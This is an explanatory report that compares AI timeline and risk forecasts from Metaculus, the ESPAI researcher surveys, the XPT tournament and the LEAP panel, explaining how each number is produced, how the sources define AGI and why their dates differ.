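# Forecasts of AI compared: crowd platforms, expert surveys and superforecaster panels

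## What are the three kinds of forecast, and how is each number produced?

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or how likely they are to have some effect. Three kinds of source publish them regularly. Crowd platforms are websites where anyone may forecast or trade on a question, and Metaculus is the most often cited on AI. Expert surveys are questionnaires sent once, or at long intervals, to people who work in a field. The longest-running series among AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Forecaster panels are fixed groups recruited to answer a set list of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two that cover AI: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025.

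Their figures can differ widely. In October 2023 AI Impacts, the research project behind ESPAI, asked AI researchers how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, within 100 years. The median answer was 5%, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). A year earlier the superforecasters in the XPT, who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The first number is about thirteen times the second, but the researchers' question also covered disempowerment and a period two decades longer. The two groups also differed in who they were, what they stood to gain and how long they thought about the question. Some of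 the gap is probably real disagreement, but how much is hard to judge without knowing how each number was produced.

### Metaculus: a median that leans towards the latest forecasts

Anyone can open an account and forecast on Metaculus. Staff write many of the questions, users propose others, and moderators edit them so that written resolution criteria define what counts as the event. Users answer a yes-or-no question by moving a slider to a probability. For a date question, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual work) will arrive, they draw a probability curve over a range of dates. Most users are unpaid. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* lists their motives as accuracy leaderboards, medals, cash prizes in some tournaments, and the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource.

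The site combines these entries into its headline figure, the community prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots. It numbers the forecasts from oldest (1) to newest (N) and gives forecast n a weight proportional to e^√n. It then takes the weighted median, which is the value with half of the total weight on either side. For a date question, it combines the users' curves with the same weights and reports the median of the combined curve.

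On a Metaculus question with 100 forecasters, the newest forecast carries about 8,000 times the weight of the oldest, and the newest 13 together carry just over half of the total weight. Thirteen active users can therefore move the aggregate even though a hundred people have made forecasts. Metaculus chose this weighting so that the aggregate would respond to news while a single outlier would have little effect.

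Users can revise their forecasts at any time until a question closes, so the community prediction can change many times in a day. It can also go stale, because by default Metaculus withdraws a forecast only after 10% of the question's lifetime has passed without an update, which is two years for a question open for twenty. Metaculus revised this rule in June 2025. The site hides the community prediction only for a while after a question opens, so most later users see it before they enter their own forecasts. This leaves fewer independent forecasts than there are forecasters.

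In a prediction market, the forecast is the price of a contract. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people stake real money on contracts that pay a fixed sum, say $1, if the event happens; on Manifold they stake play money. A $1 contract trading at 30 cents is usually read as a chance of about 30%. The price depends on who is willing to trade, and large stakes move it more than small ones, whereas Metaculus counts forecasters. Long waits for settlement also distort prices. Someone who believes the chance is 35% and pays 30 cents for a contract that settles in ten years can expect a return of about 1.6% a year, less than many savings accounts pay, so the mispricing may persist unless the platform pays interest on the stake.

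### ESPAI: thousands of three-point answers, averaged

AI Impacts has run ESPAI in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738), 2023 (2,778) and 2024 (1,580), according to its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. For the 2023 edition, the team listed everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading AI venues, five conferences and a journal, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). This list is the sampling frame, the set of people the organisers could reach. The team first wrote to two random batches of 1,003 authors, offered payment to only one batch, compared the response rates, and then offered everyone $50. Of the 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 (15%) led to a response.

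The 85% of invited researchers who didn't respond may hold different views from those who did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. AI Impacts checked one trait, seniority. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part, but 59.0% of those who did gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI, close to the 57.8% of all participants. This suggests that seniority didn't skew the results much, but it doesn't show whether people with strong feelings about AI were more likely to respond.

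The best-known result is the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ESPAI's term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. No respondent supplied that date directly. The procedure, which Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe, goes like this:

1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. A random half name the number of years until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half give the probability that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years framing).
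2. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve is a cumulative gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs towards 100%, with two adjustable parameters for its shape and scale.
3. For every future year they read the probability off each curve and take the plain average over all respondents.
4. They report the year in which this average curve crosses 50%.

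The combined forecast of the 1,714 people who answered in 2023 reached 50% in 2047. The forecast reached 50% after 17 years in the half of the sample given fixed probabilities and after 34 years in the half given fixed years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two framings equally because they did not know which was more accurate.

Averaging probabilities rather than the years people wrote down limits the effect of extreme answers. A few respondents wrote enormous numbers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) went back to the raw answers and found that the median wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, while the mean was about 1,310. Each probability lies between 0 and 100%, so a single answer can't distort the average that much. But the average may not match anyone's view. If one researcher gives a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives 10%,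 their average is 50%, which neither of them believes.

Adamczewski also criticized the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three points exactly but usually not all three, and some fits nearly ignored the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. These errors had little effect on the aggregate forecast, which was nearly the same with curves that pass through all three points. Replacing the average with a median in step 3 made a much larger difference. It lowered the probabilities in the early years and raised them later, making the forecast more confident, but Adamczewski had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

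### The panels: who counts as a superforecaster

Both panels use the label "superforecaster". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a superforecaster as someone who either finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a given year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, or did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Good Judgment Inc. keeps the list. Most of the questions used to measure their accuracy ran for two years or less, and few were about AI.

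Two other groups with track records also make forecasts about AI. Metaculus hires Pro Forecasters for client projects, mostly from the top of its leaderboards. They need at least 75 resolved questions, a year's experience and a history of explaining their forecasts clearly. Samotsvety is a small independent group of forecasters that publishes joint estimates, some of them about AI risk. The blogger Scott Alexander has singled it out for strong results in an annual forecasting contest.

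### XPT: four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted them into these fields based on their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. On AI questions, the organisers could then separate the domain experts, who knew AI professionally, from everyone else.

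Participants forecast in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts to compare reasons and update their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, participants read what another team had written and could revise their forecasts once more. The published figure for each group is the median of its members' forecasts.

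Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and predicted other participants' forecasts well (which it calls intersubjective accuracy). It wanted to find out whether these skills might be early signs of a reliable long-range forecaster. The tournament also included dozens of shorter-run questions, which can be scored against actual outcomes.

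The debate changed few minds, even among the most active participants, so the final medians mostly reflect participants' initial views. Commenters on the announcement, several of them former participants, point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, and others described threads of hasty notes and replies that took a week. Experts who stayed through months of this may differ from those who quit. One commenter offered the testable guess that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so to arguments for extinction risk.

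### LEAP: a repeated questionnaire with pay for accuracy

LEAP is a hybrid of survey and panel, and some reviews class it as an expert survey. This report counts it as a panel because the same people answer repeated waves of questions. Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the people policymakers would be most likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. Their November 2025 paper draws on 339 experts. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public also take part. The public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research, and its answers are weighted to match the makeup of the US population.

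Only 57 of the 1,640 industry professionals and 61 of the 719 computer scientists on the recruitment lists completed at least one survey. To compensate, Murphy and colleagues give more weight to respondents from groups that responded less often, using the characteristics they can observe for everyone on the lists. This weighting barely changed the headline results and, as with ESPAI, it cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded.

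The panel began monthly survey waves in June 2025 and is planned to run for at least three years. The first three waves covered, in turn, general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. Questions are repeated only from the second year, so until then a LEAP figure on a given question shows views at a single point in time. Respondents see background information and past data with each question, and write down their reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. Part of their pay depends on their accuracy.

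For a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, each person gives three numbers. They think the result has a 25% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 25% chance of being above the highest. LEAP's headline figure is the median of the experts' middle numbers, here 18%. The median expert's lowest number was 9%, which means that expert sees a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

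| Source | Who takes part | What they gain | Time spent | How often the figure changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Anyone who signs up | Rankings and medals; prizes in some tournaments | As much or as little per question as the user likes | With each new or revised forecast |
| ESPAI | Authors at leading AI venues; 15% responded in 2023 | A flat $50 in 2023, whatever the answers | One questionnaire; three pairs of numbers for each milestone | With each edition: 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 |
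| XPT | 89 superforecasters and 80 experts | Bonuses for persuading others and predicting their forecasts | Up to four months in all; about 90 minutes on one forecast, by one participant's account | Not since October 2022 |
| LEAP | Invited experts, superforecasters and a public sample | Pay that depends partly on accuracy | Per survey: 44 minutes for the median expert, 90 for the median superforecaster | New questions monthly; repeats from the second year |

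### Reading the numbers and scoring them

The median of a set of forecasts is the middle one when they are listed in order. The interquartile range runs from the value a quarter of the way up the list to the value three quarters of the way up, so it contains the middle half. This range is easy to misread because it has two meanings in this field. On a Metaculus date question, it describes the uncertainty in the crowd's combined forecast, which gives an even chance that the date falls inside the range. In a survey, it usually describes disagreement between people. For example, Adamczewski pooled ESPAI's questions on tasks and on occupations and found that the middle half of researchers put the chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 between 1% and 60%. In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51% to differences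 between experts.

Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If half the answers in a set of questions turn out to be yes, someone who gives 50% to every question is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others.

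Scoring rules also give credit for committing to an answer. The Brier score of a yes-or-no forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. Some tournaments add the squared difference for "no", which doubles every score, so Brier scores from different sources may not be directly comparable. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

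Suppose Ana gives a 99% chance that a company will release a certain AI model by the end of the year, and Ben gives 80%.

| | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Log, if it happens | Log, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (99%) | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| Ben (80%) | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |

Ana scores slightly better if the release happens and much worse if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule penalizes a confident mistake far more heavily, and its penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches certainty.

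Both rules are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example using its Baseline score, a rescaled logarithmic score that gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect forecast. A user who believes an event is 80% likely can expect 28 points from entering 80% and 21 from entering 90%. Metaculus also has a Peer score, which measures how far a user's logarithmic score is above or below those of others on the same question. Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time a question is open, so an early forecast counts for more than a last-minute one.

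Scoring does little to show which extinction forecasts are better, because nobody would be left to calculate the scores if extinction happened, and the scores would barely differ if it didn't. Suppose two people give 5% and 0.38% on the same extinction question and the deadline passes safely. Their Brier scores would be 0.0025 and about 0.00001, a gap that one middling forecast on another question would outweigh.

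## Are they all forecasting the same thing when they forecast AGI?

Metaculus, ESPAI, the XPT and LEAP have published forecasts for AGI or something close to it, but they use at least seven definitions between them. The choice of definition can change the forecast date by years or decades. In late October 2025, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in October 2027 and "general AI" in June 2033. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave dates 69 years apart for two milestones that sound almost identical.

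### The seven definitions

Weakly general AI is the easiest target. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, set four tests that a single system must pass, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- **Conversation:** pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person, of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize for text-only chat.
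- **Common sense:** score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which only background knowledge shows what a pronoun refers to.
- **Mathematics:** match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages.
- **Learning:** explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

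These tests involve no physical work, no real job and no limit on cost, so a program could pass all four and still be unable to do most of the work in an ordinary office.

Metaculus' general AI question has harder tests, which only some people could pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a play-money market that copies the question, lists them in full:

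- **Conversation:** pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
- **Robotics:** assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions, using suitable hardware.
- **Knowledge:** average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many fields, with at least 75% in every field.
- **Programming:** solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a coding benchmark, with one answer per problem.

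One integrated system has to do all of this, and a bundle of specialized programs doesn't count. The question resolves as soon as a system demonstrates all four abilities, its developers credibly state that it has them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority vote. The robotics test requires only one successful demonstration with one model car, which is much less than being able to do all manual work.

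The March 2026 copy of the Metaculus page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* doesn't include the 75% minimum. If Metaculus dropped it while the question was open, earlier and later users were forecasting slightly different events. It's also unclear how many users read the criteria this closely.

ESPAI defines its milestones by work rather than test scores. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. It also told them to think about feasibility, not adoption, so HLMI could arrive before any company used such machines widely. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this a very high bar because it covers physical as well as intellectual tasks and the machines have to be both better and cheaper. ESPAI's other milestone, full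 automation of labor (FAOL), arrives when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

The XPT had two questions of its own. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the criteria for "advanced AI", which don't include a robotics test: one system must reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, do well on APPS interview problems, and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. For the other question, participants estimated the chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists, which leaves the standard to his judgment.

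LEAP asked its AGI question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, measured against human performance in 2025. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. A footnote in the same article instead describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost. A system that performed at the 95th percentile could therefore meet the full criteria but not the footnote's description.

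| Target | Scope | Physical ability | Cost limit | What counts as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four narrow tests | None | None | A public announcement |
| Metaculus, general AI | Four harder tests | Assembling one model car | None | A demonstration, developers' statement or committee vote |
| ESPAI, HLMI | Every task | All physical tasks | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
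| ESPAI, FAOL | Every occupation | All physical occupations | Cheaper than people | Feasibility |
| XPT, advanced AI | Four tests | None | None | A publicly known system |
| XPT, Bostrom affirms AGI | Bostrom's judgment | Bostrom's judgment | Bostrom's judgment | Bostrom's affirmation |
| LEAP, AGI | Every mainly non-physical occupation | None | Up to five times human labor | Agreement by most LEAP panelists |

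### How much the wording moved ESPAI's dates

In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though the two milestones look logically close. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too.

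AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, as Grace explains in *FAQ*, so the researchers who answered about tasks shouldn't differ systematically from those who answered about occupations. Most of the gap between their answers must therefore come from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it, but they list several possible explanations, some more plausible than others.

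One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Respondents may have expected a war or another disaster to delay full automation. But on average they gave HLMI a 55% chance within 40 years and FAOL only a 25% chance within 50 years. For disruption to explain all of that difference, respondents would on average have to see a better than even chance of a disruption bad enough to prevent automation for half a century, and few of them are likely to be that pessimistic.

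Physical work can't have been the main obstacle in most respondents' minds, although they may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving it. Before giving a date for FAOL, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners and technicians with 56.

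Naming a difficult occupation may itself have led these respondents to give later dates for FAOL. Before asking about FAOL, AI Impacts also had them forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. The HLMI question includes every task, so it covers the same hard cases, but it doesn't prompt people to think of them one by one.

Some respondents may also have forecast when employers would replace their workers, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility. Even a review by specialists, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the survey's wording.

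The form of the answer mattered as well, since half of the respondents gave years and the other half gave probabilities. Adamczewski published the raw median answers from 2023:

| What respondents gave | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
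| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

The median researcher who named a year expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. The median researcher who gave a probability put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. The published forecast of 2047 combines the two halves of the sample, whose separate aggregate forecasts were 17 years apart.

Adamczewski found the same pattern for a much simpler milestone, the automation of retail sales. About 85% of the researchers who named a year for even odds chose 2043 or earlier. The other half of the sample gave probabilities instead. If they had thought the same way, most of them would have put the chance of automation by 2043 above 50%, but their median answer was exactly 50%.

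People mostly quote the 2047 HLMI date, although it is no more obvious a choice than the 2116 FAOL date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and the other 13 gave neither. In AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), the organizers had already described their own headline date as biased because it left out the FAOL answers.

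To reconcile the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, Adamczewski treated them as answers to two framings of one question and gave them equal weight. With a median instead of the average, this gave a date of 2073. That single date hides how divided the researchers were. On whether FAOL would be feasible by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near zero and another near 100%. Adamczewski concedes that a purist could call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that the experts disagree.

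These effects limit any comparison with Metaculus. Swapping "tasks" for "occupations" produced a larger shift than most disagreements between the sources, and changing the form of the answer moved the HLMI date by 17 years among researchers drawn at random from the same sample. If Metaculus and ESPAI differ by 15 years, the difference could come entirely from how people enter their forecasts. Metaculus users draw a whole curve and can see years and probabilities together, which matches neither half of the ESPAI sample. Nobody has randomly assigned Metaculus users to ESPAI's formats, so the size and even the direction of the entry format's effect are unknown.

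### Superforecasters were sensitive to wording too

The XPT results offer little support for the idea that people with strong forecasting records are less affected by wording. The median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060, but gave only a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and a 74.8% chance that he would do so by 2100. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% in about 2077.

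After the tournament, 78 superforecasters answered a survey with a more demanding definition of AGI, under which AI systems must be cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or bring about an equally profound transformation. Their median forecast was a 13% chance by 2070. Hadshar notes that the same superforecasters had given 2060 for advanced AI in the tournament. Much of this difference is reasonable, because full substitution for human labor is far harder than passing four tests and should come later.

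Other answers are harder to reconcile. The same survey included a question on "transformative AI," defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. The superforecasters' median probability was 3.8% by 2070, but only 3% by 2100 on a separate question about the same growth threshold. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second number can't be lower unless some people contradicted themselves. The AI experts' medians were even less consistent, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Participants filled in this survey alone and without the tournament's incentives, which may have made them less careful.

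### LEAP's 2050 is a conditional date

The Forecasting Research Institute split LEAP's AGI question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. The median expert put this at 80%. Panelists then forecast the year this would happen, assuming that it did. The median years were 2039 for a 25% chance, 2050 for a 50% chance and 2065 for a 75% chance.

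The 2050 date is therefore a conditional forecast. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't recognize AGI this century. Most other AGI dates do include the possibility that it never comes, so a fair comparison has to put it back. This means multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8:

| By the end of | Chance, if the panel recognizes AGI before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
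| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), halfway between 50% and 75%. If the conditional chance rises at a roughly steady rate between 2050 and 2065, that happens in 2057 or 2058. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047, which implies an overall chance of 40% by 2047 that reaches 50% some years later.

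This calculation treats the panel's medians as if they were one person's forecast. The median expert on one part of the question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose a panel has three members:

| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Panelist B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Panelist C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

Multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives 40%, but the median of the overall forecasts is 27%. Multiplying medians works when the people who are most confident that AGI will come also expect it soonest. Those two views seem to go together naturally, but we would need the individual answers to confirm that the same people held both.

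ESPAI's HLMI date is also conditional, because respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Without that assumption, the date would presumably be somewhat later, but a similar correction isn't possible because AI Impacts didn't collect respondents' estimates of how likely such a disruption is. Metaculus' questions have no such condition.

### When the panel is also the judge

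Definitions as broad as LEAP's are hard to check, because nobody is likely to compare an AI system with strong professionals in every office occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute lets the panel's own opinion settle the matter, so a panelist has to predict both when AI will meet the criteria and when most of the others will agree that it has. Agreement could come late if panelists are cautious, or early if they judge by general impressions. The institute has planned LEAP for at least three years, but the AGI question runs to 2100, so somebody would have to maintain a comparable panel for decades.

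An earlier LEAP question shows how easily readers can misinterpret this kind of forecast. The institute asked panelists to predict how their fellow panelists would describe the state of AI in 2030, with options including a "rapid" progress scenario. The average expert gave that scenario 23%. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal and other readers objected that the experts had predicted the share of panelists who would choose that scenario.

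The expected share of the panel that will choose the rapid scenario can be very different from the probability of rapid progress. Someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario should answer 23%, even if they think rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. Someone who sees a 23% chance that rapid progress happens and the whole panel recognizes it, and a 77% chance that nobody chooses that scenario, should also answer 23%. The two quantities are equal only under special assumptions, such as that the panelists always agree and are always right.

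The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the criticism. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*, both the report and the announcement now state that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say that AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. A panelist could still choose that scenario as the closest match even if several of the developments in it hadn't happened.

The AGI question in Wave 8 avoids the main problem because panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. The panel either will or won't, so a forecast of 80% is an ordinary probability. But that agreement may not coincide with the arrival of AGI.

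### Do platforms give earlier dates because their targets are narrower?

Metaculus' dates may be early because its users are forecasting something easier. In autumn 2025 their own forecasts differed by nearly six years depending on the target, with weakly general AI expected in October 2027 and general AI in June 2033. They expected AI to pass a test similar to the conversation test for general AI in May 2029, according to a separate Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). This suggests that the robotics, knowledge and programming tests together add about four years, although only 175 people had forecast on the Turing test question, compared with about 1,800 on general AI.

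The explanation also fits ESPAI. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than people could almost certainly build a model car and pass a programming test. Anyone with consistent views should therefore expect HLMI no earlier than general AI. It is unclear how much later they should expect it, because ESPAI's own dates changed so much with the wording of the question.

In March 2026, the Metaculus date for general AI was September 2032. LEAP's answers a month or two later implied even odds of AGI by a date about 25 years after that. LEAP's definition is harder to meet in that the AGI must cover every office occupation, be on sale and stay within a cost limit, but it doesn't require a robot. Because each definition has requirements the other lacks, the effect of the different definitions on the 25-year gap can't be cleanly separated from the effect of different opinions.

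The XPT allows a much better test because, as Hadshar points out, its criteria for advanced AI are harder to meet than Metaculus's criteria for weakly general AI and easier to meet than those for general AI. On 31 October 2022, when XPT participants stopped updating, Metaculus users expected weakly general AI in 2028 and general AI in 2040. If different targets fully explained the different forecasts, the XPT superforecasters' median would have fallen between those years, but it was 2060.

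The XPT question includes *Montezuma's Revenge*, which isn't among the tests for general AI, but this can hardly account for the delay, because the game is among the tests for weakly general AI, which Metaculus users expected by 2028. The forecasts also date from the same day, so timing can't explain the delay either.

Narrower targets therefore leave at least 20 years of this gap unexplained. Some of it could come from the answer format, since XPT participants gave 5%, 50% and 95% points instead of drawing a curve. Real disagreement probably contributed too. In their written arguments for later dates, some XPT participants said that Metaculus was too optimistic about AI. The XPT's experts were much closer to Metaculus. Their median for advanced AI was 2046, six years after the Metaculus date for the harder target, although only about two dozen of them answered.

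## How far apart are their dates for AGI?

In mid-2026 the median date for AGI was 2027 or 2030 among Metaculus users, depending on the question, and 2047 or 2050 in LEAP, depending on the group. In 2022 the XPT superforecasters gave 2060 for advanced AI, and in 2023 ESPAI's researchers gave 2116 for full automation of labor. Only groups within the same panel answered the same question at the same time, so many of these gaps reflect differences in wording and timing as well as opinion.

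Each forecast also has a wide range. In July 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast for weakly general AI ran from September 2026 to November 2029. The range was much wider for the harder target. In February 2025, the middle half of the forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from October 2026 to April 2038.

| Source and group | Asked | Target | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
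|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI: four narrow tests | Sept 2026 | Sept 2027 | Nov 2029 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI: four harder tests, one with a robot | — | Nov 2030 | — |
| Metaculus | Feb 2025 | General AI | Oct 2026 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2038 |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | All mainly non-physical occupations, if the panel recognizes AGI before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
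| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Same as LEAP experts | — | 2047 | — |
| ESPAI researchers | Oct 2023 | HLMI: every task | about 2032 | 2047 | — |
| ESPAI researchers | Oct 2023 | FAOL: every occupation | after 2079 | 2116 | — |
| Samotsvety | Jan 2023 | Passing a demanding Turing test | about 2029 | about 2042 | about 2083 |
| XPT superforecasters | Oct 2022 | Advanced AI: four tests, no robot | about 2048 | 2060 | — |
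| XPT experts, all fields | Oct 2022 | Advanced AI | — | 2046 | — |
| XPT experts on AI | Oct 2022 | Advanced AI | — | 2046 | — |

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but two reviews from 2026 compare the 2023 dates with other forecasts. They are *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The approximate 25% dates for HLMI, Samotsvety and the XPT come from *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

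Samotsvety gave probabilities instead of dates, which Hadshar lists as 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Linear interpolation between those points gives a 50% chance by about 2042 and a 75% chance by about 2083, though the group might have drawn a different curve.

ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2047 and the LEAP experts' date for AGI is 2050, but each was 23 or 24 years away at the time of its survey. The LEAP date assumes that the panel recognizes AGI before 2100. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast reaches 50% in about 2057.

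### The gaps are smaller for a 25% chance

80,000 Hours compared the years by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance, which are much closer together than the 50% dates. In February 2026, Metaculus users gave general AI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The researchers ESPAI surveyed gave HLMI a 25% chance by about 2032, three years later than Metaculus, but their 50% date was 14 years later.

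LEAP's experts fit the same pattern. Allowing for the possibility that AGI never comes, their forecasts imply a 25% chance of it by 2041 or 2042, if the chance rises steadily between the points they gave. That is about 13 years later than the Metaculus date for a 25% chance, and the gap is roughly twice as long for a 50% chance. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long AGI could take if it doesn't come soon.

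ESPAI's 25% date is early partly because of averaging. A minority who expect HLMI within a few years can raise the combined probability to 25% while most respondents' own probabilities are still well below that.

80,000 Hours concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that expert opinion can neither confirm nor exclude. Its review gives some weight to every group, including the leaders of AI companies. Their forecasts in January 2025 were the earliest, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2026, but they had an incentive to promote their products. The review doesn't include LEAP, whose experts were more doubtful. They gave AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, so their estimate for 2030 must be lower. A chance well below 20% can still be worth preparing for, so this doesn't contradict the review's conclusion, but it makes early AGI look more like a minority view than the review's figures do.

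### Nearly the same question in October 2022

The closest thing to a direct comparison between a panel and Metaculus comes from the XPT superforecasters' 2022 forecasts. Hadshar points out that the XPT question has only some of the criteria in Metaculus' general AI question and leaves out the robotics test, though 80,000 Hours treats the two targets as identical.

Even so, on 31 October 2022 the superforecasters' date for AGI was 2060, 20 years later than the Metaculus users' date of 2040. It was 32 years later than the Metaculus users' date for weakly general AI.

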